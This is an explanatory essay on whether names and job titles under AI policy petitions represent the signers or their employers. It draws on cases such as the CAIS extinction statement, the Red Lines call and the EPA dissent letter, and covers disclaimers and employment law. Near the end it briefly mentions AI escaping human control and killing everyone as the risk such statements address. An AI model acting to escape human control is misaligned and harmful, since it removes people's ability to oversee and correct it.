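# Personal signatures and institutional endorsement in AI policy statements

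## Whose view a name under a statement represents

Organisers of a public statement on AI policy draft a sentence or a page about what governments or companies ought to do, then publish it with the names of the people and organisations that signed it, so that readers can see who agrees. Most people who sign also give an affiliation, which is their employer or job title. The affiliation distinguishes them from others with the same name, and it also lends the signature some of the employer's standing. This matters most at frontier AI companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which develop the most capable models. Since 2023, their staff and executives have signed several warnings about the technology they build.

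When a company's chief scientist signs such a statement with their title and the company says nothing, it may be unclear whether the signature represents the company's view. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, a petition for an international agreement on what AI must never do, presents a similar case. It lists Jakub Pachocki as Chief Scientist of OpenAI, but OpenAI is not on the separate list of organisations on the same page. Visitors who want to sign must choose between a form for individuals and one for organisations, so the organisers plainly regard the two as different acts. The list of organisations is open to AI developers and includes Z.ai, a Chinese company that builds language models.

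Pachocki called for red lines, but OpenAI did not. Readers still learn from his title that OpenAI's most senior scientist wants binding international limits on AI and will say so publicly while holding the job. They can't tell whether the company agrees, disagrees, has never discussed the matter or doesn't usually comment, because its silence is consistent with all of these.

Six statements have supplied most of the hard cases since 2023:

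- The pause letter, 22 March 2023: the nonprofit Future of Life Institute (FLI) asked for six months without training models larger than GPT-4, according to the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023).
- The extinction-risk statement, 30 May 2023: a single sentence from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety (CAIS), which announced it in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023).
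- The Global Call for AI Red Lines, 22 September 2025: the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) began it with two partners, The Future Society and the Center for Human-Compatible AI, as the organisers' post *Global Call for AI Red Lines Signed by Nobel Laureates* records.
- The Statement on Superintelligence, 22 October 2025: FLI again, this time for a ban on developing AI vastly more capable than humans until scientists broadly agree that it is safe, as reported in Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025).
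- "We Will Not Be Divided", February 2026: a letter from Google and OpenAI staff to their own leaders about military uses of AI, which the blogger Reece (2026) was quoting by 27 February.
- "Pacing the Frontier", 28 July 2026: a request from employees of frontier AI companies that the US government support tools for slowing AI development. The nonprofits Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI helped to organise it, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*.

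### Five kinds of support

Support for a statement comes in five kinds, and a single list of names can mix several of them.

| Kind of support | Who is committed | Who can withdraw it | What a reader may infer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A private person's signature | The signer | The signer | This person agrees with the text |
| A signature with an affiliation | The signer | The signer; the employer can only distance itself | Someone in that post agrees and accepts being seen to agree |
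| A chief executive's signature | The signer, with the organisation's reputation in tow | The signer; a board can contradict the signature but cannot unsign it | The person who directs the organisation agrees; its own position is probably near, but unstated |
| An organisation's endorsement | The organisation | Whoever holds authority in it, now or later | The organisation has taken a position; its staff may think otherwise |
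| A government's signature | The state, as far as the text binds it | The state, under its own law and the terms of the text | The position outlasts the officials who signed |

A private person's signature represents only that person's view. Stephen Fry is on the Red Lines list as a writer, director and actor, so readers won't take his signature as an employer's view. Someone who has an employer but signs in a personal capacity also claims to sign only for themselves, without authority to commit or speak for anyone else.

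Readers can take an affiliation listed beside a signature as the institution's endorsement, but it only records where the signer worked on a certain date. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* listed Anca Dragan as an associate professor at the University of California, Berkeley, and Ilya Sutskever as OpenAI's chief scientist. Both names appear again in July 2026 on "Pacing the Frontier", where Dragan is a vice president at Google and Sutskever is at Safe Superintelligence. Their support went with them when they changed jobs, which suggests that it was their own and not their employers'.

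Some signatories have more than one affiliation. Dawn Song signed the 2023 and 2025 texts as a Berkeley professor and the 2026 one as a vice president for AI research at Meta, though The Decoder points out that Song still teaches at Berkeley. Song could therefore have lent the 2026 petition the standing of either a university or a company, and the company's was obviously more useful for a statement by employees of AI companies. Other entries give an affiliation but no name. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) includes a copy of the list, saved on the first day, with lines that read only "Anonymous" and then OpenAI, Google, Meta or Anthropic, although the companies themselves had not signed.

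Signers sometimes add a disclaimer. *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight* (Nolan, 2026) reports that more than 30 OpenAI and Google DeepMind employees, including Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, backed Anthropic in a court case against the US government in March 2026 and said they did so in a personal capacity. The *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) website has a similar disclaimer above the signers' comments but none on the list of signatories, which includes their titles. Whatever its legal effect, a disclaimer from an ordinary employee mostly states what was already true, that they are signing for themselves. "We Will Not Be Divided" hardly needed one. Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in 'solidarity' with Anthropic* reported that its signers were urging their own companies to refuse the Pentagon's demands, so they were clearly not speaking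 for those companies.

An institutional endorsement requires the organisation to declare its support through someone it has authorised to do so. Philosophers have studied more generally how individuals act and speak for groups. Ludwig (2017), in *Proxy Agency*, describes how one person's act can, under the right conditions, count as the act of a group. For example, when lawyers file the papers, the corporation has filed for bankruptcy. Lackey (2018), in *Group Assertion*, argues that groups mostly assert things through authorised spokespersons, and distinguishes group assertion from cases where several people each contribute a part and the result is only a collection of individual assertions.

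A petition's signers agree on one text and might well count as a group, but that group consists only of the signers. Even if every engineer at Anthropic signed, Anthropic would not have made a statement. Garibay Garcia, in *Authority and group assertion*, rejects the standard division of group assertion into a joint kind and a spokesperson kind, so the theory is not settled. For a reader of petitions, it is enough to check, more crudely, whether someone with the power to commit the organisation used that power in this case.

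The test works because the same person can pass it for one statement and fail it for another. In June 2026 Pachocki and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote a post calling for an international body that could slow AI development. It appeared on OpenAI's own blog, so Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog* described it as something "the company wrote". A separate OpenAI policy document quotes Pachocki's call for "extreme caution" and builds the company's own commitments around it. OpenAI spoke as a company in both documents, which it had not done in the Red Lines petition that Pachocki signed, and this difference did not require any change in his job.

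An institution does not always endorse a view by publishing it on its website. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge has a page, CSER's *Response to Pause Giant AI Experiments*, which points to an interview in which one of its researchers, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, explained why he signed the pause letter. The page presents this as a researcher's response, so the centre is sharing news about a colleague without endorsing his view or the letter.

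A signature most clearly represents an organisation's view when the organisation itself signs. *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) describes a July 2026 statement in favour of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Its signatories were companies, including NVIDIA, Amazon and, later, OpenAI. Anthropic did not sign but published its own position three days afterwards, so readers did not have to guess what its absence meant.

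As with organisations, an official's signature is not the state's. Ted Lieu signed the CAIS sentence as a member of the US House of Representatives, and Anna Ascani, a vice president of the Italian Chamber of Deputies, is on the Red Lines list, but neither signature committed the United States or Italy to anything. Ludwig's example of a state acting is the Senate ratifying a treaty, by which the United States enters into it. The state's obligations then depend on the instrument. The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI sets binding rules for the states that join, while a summit declaration is usually little more than a government's promise.

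### The chief executive

A chief executive's signature is presented in the same way as everyone else's. The CAIS list has Altman as "CEO, OpenAI", directly between Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, with no note on whether the three companies agree. A reader can assume that a chief scientist has no authority to commit the employer, but that assumption is usually false for a chief executive. Speaking for the company is part of the job, and Altman could presumably have arranged for OpenAI to endorse the sentence if he had wanted it to. His name and title still don't establish whether he was speaking for the company when he signed.

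In 2023 most readers treated the distinction between personal and institutional endorsement as a formality. Time described the CAIS statement as the most unified yet by the chief executives of the leading AI companies, and contrasted it with the pause letter, which the most powerful people at those firms had not signed. CAIS encouraged this reading. Its press release grouped executives by company and added that Meta's leaders had not signed, a detail that matters only if readers are counting support by company.

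There are still good reasons not to treat the signature of an organisation's head as the organisation's own. The Red Lines list includes Dan Hendrycks, who directs CAIS, and Sneha Revanur, who founded and leads the advocacy group Encode, and both organisations signed separately. It also includes Thibaut Bruttin, director general of Reporters Without Borders, but not the organisation itself. If a head's signature counted as the organisation's, the separate signatures from CAIS and Encode would be redundant, and leaving out Reporters Without Borders would be a mistake.

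Anthropic made the same distinction in July 2026, treating its chief executive's signature as separate from its own support. After Amodei signed "Pacing the Frontier", the company issued its own statement, which thezvi quotes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*: "We support this petition, signed by our CEO". The statement goes on to mention co-founders and senior staff. The distinction holds even if the company's motive was publicity.

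Around the time Altman signed the extinction-risk sentence, he was calling for global regulation of AI and also, as Time noted, pushing back against the European Union's proposals for it. Signing the sentence was consistent with opposing those proposals, because it asks for a "global priority" and names no law. His signature therefore gave very little evidence of how OpenAI would treat a particular bill.

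A chief executive's signature is good evidence of where an organisation is heading, but it is not an institutional endorsement until the organisation endorses the statement in its own name. The evidence is stronger when the signer has more control over the organisation. A founder who controls the votes can largely decide its position, while an appointed director may sign a statement that the board or members they answer to disagree with.

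A chief executive's missing signature is harder to interpret. Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for 'red lines' on AI* observed at the launch that senior staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had signed the Red Lines call, but none of the companies' heads had. Altman's absence, together with OpenAI's silence, may mean that the company opposed the call, but he may equally have disliked the end-of-2026 deadline or never got round to signing. A company can also be involved in a statement without signing it. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped to shape the wording of "Pacing the Frontier", a petition whose signatories are all individuals.

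### The Russell-Einstein Manifesto

In 1955, the philosopher Bertrand Russell, Albert Einstein and nine other scientists tried to leave institutions out of a public warning about nuclear war. Russell wrote the statement, the others signed it, and he published it on 9 July. *The Russell-Einstein Manifesto* (Russell and Einstein, 1955) states that the signatories speak simply as human beings, and not on behalf of any "nation, continent or creed". The Pugwash organisation's copy lists the eleven names without titles, universities or countries.

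Russell's signers went further than a modern disclaimer does by asking readers to set their memberships aside entirely. An employee who signs in a personal capacity denies speaking for an employer, but readers still see an employee. Russell's signers did keep some claim to authority. The text reports that among experts "the men who know most are the most gloomy", and its readers knew that Einstein and Linus Pauling were leading scientists. Famous people can drop their affiliations and still be recognized, but a research engineer at OpenAI who did so would leave readers with a name that means nothing to them. "Pacing the Frontier" therefore identifies its signers, collectively, as employees.

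The signers' memberships still mattered behind the scenes. According to McMaster University's *Remember your humanity, and forget the rest*, Einstein agreed with Russell that the list had to be politically balanced, and Russell worried that pro-Soviet organisations might taint the project by association. Balance matters only if readers will sort the signers into camps despite the request in the first paragraph.

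The manifesto is also an early example of how personal a signature is. Einstein died a few months before publication, as the National WWII Museum's *Standing against "Universal Death"* recounts, so nobody could then withdraw his name or amend what he had agreed to. Two living signers added reservations in notes beneath the list of names. Frédéric Joliot-Curie wanted the call to renounce war to specify war "as a means of settling differences between States", and wanted any limits on national sovereignty to be agreed by all and in the interests of all. Hermann Muller accepted the passage on reducing armaments only if it meant a balanced reduction of all armaments.

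## Signing as an individual: wording, employer rules and risks

An engineer asked by email to support an AI statement has to decide whether to be named, how much detail about their job to list, what disclaimer to add, and whether to write a comment. The form often fixes some of these choices, so it helps to ask the organisers how the published list will look.

### Titles and disclaimers

Signing with only a name gives the employer the least to object to, but for most people it gives readers no sense of the signatory's expertise. Adding an occupation, such as "machine learning researcher", shows some expertise without bringing in the employer. Naming the employer helps when the job gives the signatory relevant knowledge. Someone who trains models at Google DeepMind, for example, knows things about those models that an outsider doesn't. The exact title usually adds little and can do harm. A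 head of policy's job is to speak for the company, so readers can reasonably take that signature as the company's view. People in such jobs should describe their field instead, or get the employer's written agreement.

These model wordings suit some common situations:

| Signer | Wording | What it achieves |
|---|---|---|
| Employee | "Signed in a personal capacity. Affiliation given for identification only." | Tells readers not to count the employer as a supporter |
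| Employee of a company that is itself in the news over the issue | "I sign for myself. My employer has not endorsed this statement." | Answers the question a reporter would otherwise ask |
| Chief executive | "I sign as an individual. [Company] has taken no position on this statement." | Separates the two views, if the company agrees that this is so |
| Employee who wants to keep the employer out of it | "Research engineer at a frontier AI company" | Shows relevant experience, though readers can't check it |
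| US federal employee | "Signed on my own time. My views do not necessarily represent those of [agency] or the United States." | Follows the language of the federal ethics rules |
| Former employee | "Formerly OpenAI (2021–2024), now at [employer]" | Shows both the experience and any present interest |

A single disclaimer above the list covers every signatory, but people copy individual entries into articles and posts without it. A signer with reason to worry can ask for the disclaimer in their own entry too. Wording that describes the employer's position has to be true, and it can become outdated if the employer later endorses the statement, as Anthropic did with "Pacing the Frontier" after its chief executive had signed it.

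### Signing anonymously

In June 2024, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) asked AI companies to let employees raise concerns about risk without punishment. Its thirteen signatories were current and former employees of these companies, and the list suggests that those who had left felt more able to sign openly. Six of the eight former employees gave their names, but only one of the five current employees did, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind. The other four current employees all worked at OpenAI and are listed as "Anonymous".

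An anonymous signature still shows that somebody inside the company agrees, provided the organisers checked that the signer works there, but readers can't judge that person's seniority or expertise. Anonymity protects the signer only partly, because the organisers may keep the name on file and colleagues in a small team may guess it. It does leave the signer free to be named later, which matters because a name is hard to withdraw after even a day in public.

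In *The Open Letter*, Kristian Hammond, a computer scientist at Northwestern University, argued that the letter's signers should have warned the public about AI's dangers instead of about agreements they had signed, and asked what they feared: "OpenAI taking all their money?" Some of them did fear something close to that, because OpenAI had required departing staff to sign lifelong non-disparagement agreements or risk losing their vested equity, a practice it dropped only in May 2024. Hammond has a point that the letter contains little about the risks of AI, but people who can't safely describe a risk have to deal with the agreement first.

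### Adding a comment

A comment lets a signer explain or narrow their agreement, as Joliot-Curie and Muller did in 1955. It is also the only part of the page that the signer alone has written, so it is where they are most likely to disclose something confidential. "I have trained large models for five years and I think governments need this option" discloses nothing confidential, but "Our latest evaluation convinced me" refers to unpublished results and probably breaches a confidentiality agreement.

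Comments also attract more attention than the text they accompany. In April 2025 twelve former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company, and one of them, Todor Markov, attached a three-page declaration that called Altman "a person of low integrity". In *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk's lawsuit*, Sharon Goldman (2025) reported the group's argument that OpenAI had abandoned its nonprofit mission, but the headline went on to mention Markov's remark.

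### What a disclaimer does in law

An organisation can sometimes be bound by a person it never authorised, which lawyers call apparent authority. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, a standard summary of US agency law, requires that an outsider reasonably believe the person acts for the organisation, and that this belief trace back to something the organisation did. For example, if a company makes someone its purchasing manager and suppliers get used to filling that person's orders, the company will probably have to pay for the next order even if it had privately told the manager to stop buying.

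The second condition usually fails because typing "Google" into a form is the signer's act, not Google's. That condition is harder to rule out for a chief executive, since a company that appoints one invites outsiders to deal with that person as its representative. A disclaimer on the same page as the signature defeats the first condition, because nobody can then reasonably believe that the signature commits the company. In practice the doctrine seldom matters for AI statements, because most of them ask governments to act and don't require a company to do anything. It could matter for a text that contains a promise, for example to give outside evaluators access to models before release.

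The disclaimer is addressed to readers and doesn't bind the employer. It doesn't release the signer from a confidentiality agreement or a company rule on talking to the press, or stop the employer from objecting to the signature. The First Amendment restrains governments, so the US Constitution doesn't prevent a private company from dismissing someone for an opinion. Most American employees work "at will", which means that the employer can dismiss them without a good reason, but not for a reason that a statute forbids.

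The National Labor Relations Act forbids some employer restrictions on signing. It protects employees who act together for "mutual aid or protection", and signing a letter with colleagues is acting together. In *Eastex v. NLRB* (1978), the Supreme Court applied this protection to a union newsletter that criticised a presidential veto of a higher minimum wage, because wages affect people as workers. The Court added that some activity is too loosely connected to the workplace to be protected. A call for a treaty on superintelligence probably falls into that category. The demands in "Right to Warn" about non-disparagement clauses and vested equity are much closer to ordinary labour disputes.

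The Act often doesn't protect senior signers, because it excludes supervisors. Other signers take a risk if they criticise their employer's product. In *Jefferson Standard* (1953), the Supreme Court upheld the dismissal of television technicians who had attacked their station's programmes in a handbill without linking the attack to their labour dispute. An employer might cite that case against a researcher who publicly calls the company's model dangerous.

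California law may be more useful to staff in San Francisco and Mountain View. Sections 1101 and 1102 of the state's Labor Code forbid employers to control their employees' political activities or to threaten dismissal for that purpose. In 1979 the California Supreme Court read "political activities" broadly enough to include championing a cause. A petition for AI legislation seems to fit, but how a court would treat a letter aimed at the employer is less clear. An employer with a separate, genuine reason can still dismiss the signer. New York's equivalent is much narrower. It covers running for office, campaigning for candidates and political fundraising, which leaves out most open letters.

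### Rules for federal employees and professors

US federal ethics rules limit how employees may use their official titles. Under 5 CFR 2635.702, employees may not use a title in a way that "could reasonably be construed to imply" that the government endorses their personal activities. 5 CFR 2635.807, which covers teaching, speaking and writing outside the job, allows the title as one of several biographical details if it is no more prominent than the others. It also allows the title on an article in a scientific or professional journal if the article carries a reasonably prominent disclaimer that satisfies the agency.

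A petition isn't a journal article, and a list with only a name, a title and an agency doesn't give several biographical details. If signing counts as "writing", a strict reader of the second rule would want federal scientists to omit the title or list it among other facts, such as a degree and a field of research. The dispute over the Environmental Protection Agency letter showed that one agency's ethics office took a more relaxed view in 2025.

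Universities tend to restrict the use of their names more than they restrict their professors' opinions. At the University of California, the restriction is state law, under section 92000 of the Education Code. Without the Regents' permission, nobody may use the university's name to suggest that it supports or opposes an organisation, or display the name to promote a political movement. The law exempts accurate statements about a person's qualifications and employment. Signing as "Associate professor, UC Berkeley", roughly as Anca Dragan did on the extinction-risk statement, should therefore be safe. A petition headed "UC Berkeley calls for a pause" would not be safe without permission, even if every signer taught there.

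Professors also have a professional norm to follow. In its 1940 statement on academic freedom, the American Association of University Professors asks those who speak as citizens to "make every effort to indicate that they are not speaking for the institution", and a one-line disclaimer is enough to do this.

### The brief for Anthropic

In March 2026, Jeff Dean and other Google and OpenAI employees made a court filing that combined prominent job titles with a disclaimer. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to lift its limits on the use of its models for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. Anthropic sued on 9 March. Within hours, employees of its two rivals asked to file an amicus brief, an argument to the court from people outside the case. Gizmodo's *Google and OpenAI Just Filed a Legal Brief in Support of Anthropic* counted 37 signatories.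 Besides Dean, they included Kathy Korevec, a director of product at Google Labs, and Leo Gao, a member of OpenAI's technical staff.

Protect Democracy, the nonprofit that filed the brief, uses a short disclaimer in *Safeguarding frontier AI labs' guardrails from government overreach* (2026), stating that the employees filed "in their personal capacities". The signers argued that Anthropic's concerns were technically sound, that the government's response was an arbitrary use of power, and that punishing one company would damage the whole industry. They wrote of Anthropic's two limits, "we agree that these guardrails must be in place".

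The signers listed their employers partly for procedural reasons, even if they were speaking only for themselves. A judge deciding whether to read an outsider's brief wants to know who filed it and why they care, and in the federal appeals courts Rule 29 requires a statement of the filer's identity and interest. OpenAI and Google employees also filed in an appeals court, according to MLex's *OpenAI, Google employees support Anthropic's AI 'red lines'*.

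Naming the 37 engineers' employers also made the brief much more persuasive. Its claims about what current AI systems can't reliably do are more credible from people who build such systems. The signers were also defending a competitor whose exclusion stood to benefit their own employers. Nolan reported that OpenAI had reached its own deal with the Pentagon hours after Anthropic's talks collapsed.

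Reporters led with the most impressive name. *Jeff Dean, Google Chief Scientist, and other AI researchers at Google* (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2026), a post on a blog about AI lawsuits, gives Dean's title in the headline and puts "In their personal capacities" in a separate sentence in the text. On 12 March Judge Rita Lin (2026), in *Order re Amicus Curiae Briefs*, granted all five requests then pending. Her later order for a preliminary injunction referred to the supporting briefs collectively, so it's doubtful that Dean's name affected the ruling.

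Google's next actions suggest that the disclaimer was accurate and that the signature of Dean, Google's chief scientist, did not reflect company policy. Alex Turner, then a researcher at Google DeepMind, had persuaded Dean to sign and was also trying to stop Google from making its own military deal. In an essay for Transformer, Turner recounts that Google signed with the Pentagon anyway, reportedly with even fewer restrictions than OpenAI had accepted.

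The OpenAI signers took less of a risk because they agreed with their chief executive on this question. Altman had already written publicly on 28 February that the government's decision was "very bad".

### Former employees

The twelve former OpenAI employees who asked to be heard in *Musk v. OpenAI* no longer needed to say that they weren't speaking for the company. Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig filed their request on 11 April 2025. Four of them, Jacob Hilton, Daniel Kokotajlo, William Saunders and Carroll Wainwright, had also signed "Right to Warn" by name.

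Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused the proposed brief, stating in her order that it contained factual assertions and "does not assist the Court's understanding of the legal issues". She was deciding whether to dismiss parts of the case. At that stage a judge asks whether the complaint would succeed if its allegations were true, so new evidence from former insiders is of little use. The brief for Anthropic came at a better time, when Lin was considering an emergency order and the effect on the rest of the industry was relevant. The two outcomes are therefore weak evidence of whether courts prefer current or former employees.

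Leaving a company removes the fear of dismissal, but other ties remain. Markov told Goldman that a large part of his savings was in OpenAI equity and that he stood to lose a lot of money if Musk won, which makes his criticism more credible. He had also joined Anthropic, and OpenAI pointed out in its response that some of the group now worked there. A reader who sees only "formerly OpenAI" misses both facts. Nanda's entry in "Right to Warn" is a better model because it gives both his current and previous employers.

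### Whistleblower law since 2024

"Right to Warn" criticized ordinary whistleblower protections for focusing on illegal activity when many of the risks that worried its signers weren't yet regulated. California has since filled part of that gap with its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which came into force in January 2026. The Act forbids developers of frontier models to punish certain employees for reporting a violation of the Act, or a specific and substantial danger to public safety from a catastrophic risk, even if no law has been broken. It also bars contracts that would prevent such reports and requires the largest developers to set up an anonymous internal reporting channel.

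SB 53's new protection doesn't cover signing an open letter. It applies to employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, which excludes most engineers. It covers reports to the state's attorney general, federal authorities, or people inside the company with the power to act, but not reports to the public. The employee also has to disclose information, and a statement such as "Governments should negotiate a treaty" is an opinion that reveals nothing about the company. The 2024 letter had asked for freedom to go to the public when internal channels fail, which SB 53 doesn't provide.

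European law goes a little further. The EU's Whistleblower Directive, which has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, can protect a person who goes public after official channels have failed or when the public is in imminent danger. But it too protects only reports of breaches, so it doesn't cover a signer who just wants a change in policy.

### The Environmental Protection Agency letter

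The best-documented test of titles and disclaimers comes from outside AI. On 30 June 2025, staff of the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) published a "Declaration of Dissent" against their leaders' treatment of science. About 270 current and former employees signed, according to a letter from 22 senators (Office of Senator Van Hollen, 2026). Many gave their job titles, and the declaration stated that the signers were acting in a personal capacity and on their own time.

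On 3 July the EPA put 139 employees who had signed a letter of dissent on paid leave, according to Axios' *EPA places 139 on leave over letter bashing Trump policies* (2025). The Washington Examiner's *EPA staffers who signed letter of dissent against Trump administration* (2025) put the number at 144. An agency spokesperson accused "career bureaucrats" of undermining the administration's agenda and noted that the signers had used their official titles. EPA head Lee Zeldin complained that they had written "as agency employees, using their official work title" and had spread misinformation. The names were removed from the public version the same day, according to a report by Kanishka Singh, but this was too late to protect the signers.

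The EPA's ethics office had already cleared the signers. Internal emails obtained by Kevin Bogardus (2026), in *Zeldin disciplined EPA dissenters after ethics office found no 'concern'*, show that the office's director, Justina Fugh, considered on 1 July whether they had misused their positions. Fugh concluded that they hadn't, because the petition stated "on its face" that they were acting in a personal capacity. This is essentially the test in 5 CFR 2635.702.

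A day later an EPA employment lawyer, Nate Nichols, sent an email warning against any retaliation. *Trump EPA punished dissenters despite 'legal risk' warning* (Bogardus, 2026) reports that Nichols thought the letter was probably protected under *Pickering v. Board of Education*. In that 1968 case the Supreme Court weighed public employees' right to speak as citizens on matters of public concern against the government's interest in running its services. The EPA put the signers on leave the day after Nichols sent the email, which it now describes as preliminary advice from a staff lawyer.

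The EPA eventually accused signers of "Conduct Unbecoming of a Federal Employee", rather than of anything to do with their titles, on the ground that staff must avoid behaviour that could harm morale or foster disharmony. While they were on leave, the agency searched their work computers and email accounts and ordered them to answer a survey about whether they had used government resources to view or sign the letter. Anyone signing a contentious statement should both read and sign it at home on a personal device.

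At least 15 people seem to have lost their jobs and at least 50 lost two weeks' pay, but counts of the punishments differ. In September 2025 the employees' union reported about 100 unpaid two-week suspensions, nine firings of probationary employees and six notices of removal, according to Bloomberg Government's *EPA Suspends Dozens of Employees Who Signed Letter of Dissent* (2025). By March 2026 the union counted nine employees removed for misconduct, six probationary workers dismissed and more than 50 suspensions served. The senators put the dismissals at 20 and wrote that the agency had suspended everyone else who had been on leave.

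Using a title evidently didn't determine which signers were punished. One employee told WBUR (2025) that she had signed with her full name and never received a leave notice, and that she knew of no union representative who had received one. Agencies also responded differently to similar letters. Stand Up for Science, the nonprofit that organised the EPA letter, helped to coordinate others at the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and NASA, as Grace van Deelen reported in the magazine *Eos*. According to Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility (PEER), which represents six of the fired EPA staff, NASA disciplined nobody, and most signers at the NIH faced no action, though one spent about six months on paid leave. The Federal Emergency Management Agency put more than a dozen signers of another letter on leave for eight months and then reinstated them.

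The letters may have differed in tone and in how they displayed titles, but the attitude of each agency's leaders explains the different outcomes better than the wording of a disclaimer does. Even so, that wording is now among the six fired employees' best evidence. They appealed in December 2025 to the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' cases, and the appeal was still pending in April 2026. A software engineer at OpenAI or Google who signed the same kind of letter could not make a *Pickering* argument.

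### Signers at AI companies

No frontier AI company is publicly known to have punished an employee for signing a policy statement. The closest case is OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, around the start of October 2026. *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (Huo, 2026) reports that they told NPR the company had punished them for being outspoken about safety. OpenAI said it dismissed them because they had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, 2026).

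Korbak, Wang and Balesni do not attribute their dismissal to a signature. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, their letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies, disputes the company's account of their contacts with outside organisations, denies that they leaked to the press, and explains how Wang accidentally opened an executive's email. Wang had coined the term "pacing", which the petition "Pacing the Frontier" then made popular, but the letter also mentions that 394 OpenAI employees signed the petition. If signing had been the offence, hundreds of others would have committed it too.

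The case is still relevant to signers. All three say they acted within the norms of the time and that colleagues now can't tell what is allowed. An employee who reads about the dismissals may well decide to keep quiet, whatever the real reason for them was. A personal-capacity disclaimer also doesn't address the stated reason, which was the handling of sensitive information.

Google has dismissed employees for protests that went beyond signing a statement. In April 2024 it fired about 50 after sit-ins at its offices over a cloud-computing contract with Israel, citing the disruption. "We Will Not Be Divided" is a closer test of what happens when staff sign against their employer's wishes, since it opposed deals that the signers' own leaders were considering. Nearly 900 Google and OpenAI employees signed it, by Nolan's count, and no dismissals for signing have come to light, though a missed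 promotion or a quiet removal from a project would be much harder to see from outside. The known departures from that dispute were voluntary. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led hardware and robotics at OpenAI, resigned over its Pentagon deal, and Turner left Google DeepMind after Google signed its own.

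## Wording a statement, and what its signers agree to

Organisers want a statement to be informative and to attract many signers, but these aims conflict. Readers learn more about what the signers think from each definite claim, but each one also gives someone a reason not to sign.

Dan Hendrycks of CAIS kept the 2023 extinction-risk statement to 22 words to limit disagreement over its content. Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*, reported that Hendrycks hoped to unite experts who disagreed about the exact risks and remedies, and thought that "a very large menu of 30 potential interventions" would dilute the message. Meyer (2023), in *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers*, quotes his concern that "people might object to small details."

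### What an extra claim costs

Suppose that in a group of 1,000 AI researchers, 90% believe that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, 70% think governments should license the most capable models, and 50% want every company to stop training larger models for six months. If people sign a statement only when they accept every claim in it, the number who would sign one making all three claims depends on how much the three opinions overlap.

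The opinions are independent if knowing what someone thinks about one claim doesn't help predict what they think about the others. The shares then multiply, so 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 31.5% would sign a text with all three claims. The opinions are nested if everyone who wants the pause also wants licences, and everyone who wants licences also believes in the danger. In that case, the 50% who agree with the least popular claim would sign.

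| Claims in the text | Signers if opinions are independent | Signers if opinions are nested |
|---|---|---|
| Danger | 900 | 900 |
| Danger and licences | 630 | 700 |
| Danger, licences and a pause | 315 | 500 |

The number can be lower than 315. If no one rejects more than one of the three claims, then 100, 300 and 500 people drop out and only 100 remain. A drafter who has polled the group on each claim separately therefore knows only that between 100 and 500 people would sign the whole text. Asking a sample of the group about the whole text would be more useful.

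When claims about AI differ only in how drastic they are, people who accept the stronger claim probably almost always accept the weaker one too. Hardly anyone wants a pause without also seeing a danger, so a statement that already asks for a pause loses almost nobody by mentioning the danger. Claims about different subjects overlap less in their supporters. Some researchers who worry about biased algorithms think that talk of extinction distracts from that problem, so a statement covering both may lose people from either camp. Long lists lose the most support. If Hendrycks had included thirty interventions, each accepted by 95% of his experts independently of the others, only about 21% would have accepted all thirty.

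The organisers of a petition asking the New York Times not to reveal the blogger Scott Alexander's real name also kept their text narrow, leaving out any wider complaint about the newspaper and any endorsement of his writing. One of them recalled, in a comment under *Statement on AI Extinction Signed by AGI Labs Top Academics* on the forum LessWrong, that more prominent people signed as a result. This is only one organiser's impression, but it is consistent with the fact that each added claim can give people another reason not to sign.

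Softening a claim usually gains signers, but it can also provoke new objections. The Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025 called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be built safely and the public strongly supported building it. Dean Ball, an AI policy writer and former White House adviser, objected to these conditions for lifting the ban. thezvi, in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, quotes Ball as saying he "would have remained silent" about a text that simply opposed ever building it. Ball couldn't see how existing research would continue under a rule that demanded proof of safety first. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had signed, guessed that the drafters included the conditions to win over people like Ball. thezvi doubts, probably rightly, that Ball would have kept quiet, but the drafters evidently didn't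 get the credit they might have expected for the compromise.

### The extinction-risk sentence, phrase by phrase

The CAIS sentence begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI". Mitigating a risk means reducing it, which could involve anything from better safety tests to a worldwide ban. The phrase "the risk" presupposes that there is one, but the sentence gives no probability, date or explanation of how AI might kill everyone. It also doesn't specify whether the danger is an AI system that escapes human control or a person who uses AI to design a pathogen.

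People with very different expectations could therefore sign. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who expects superintelligent AI to kill everyone by default, told Sullivan in *What is the real point of all these letters warning about AI?* that the sentence was "a tent large enough to include me" because it sounds true both to people like him and to those who think the problem is more or less under control.

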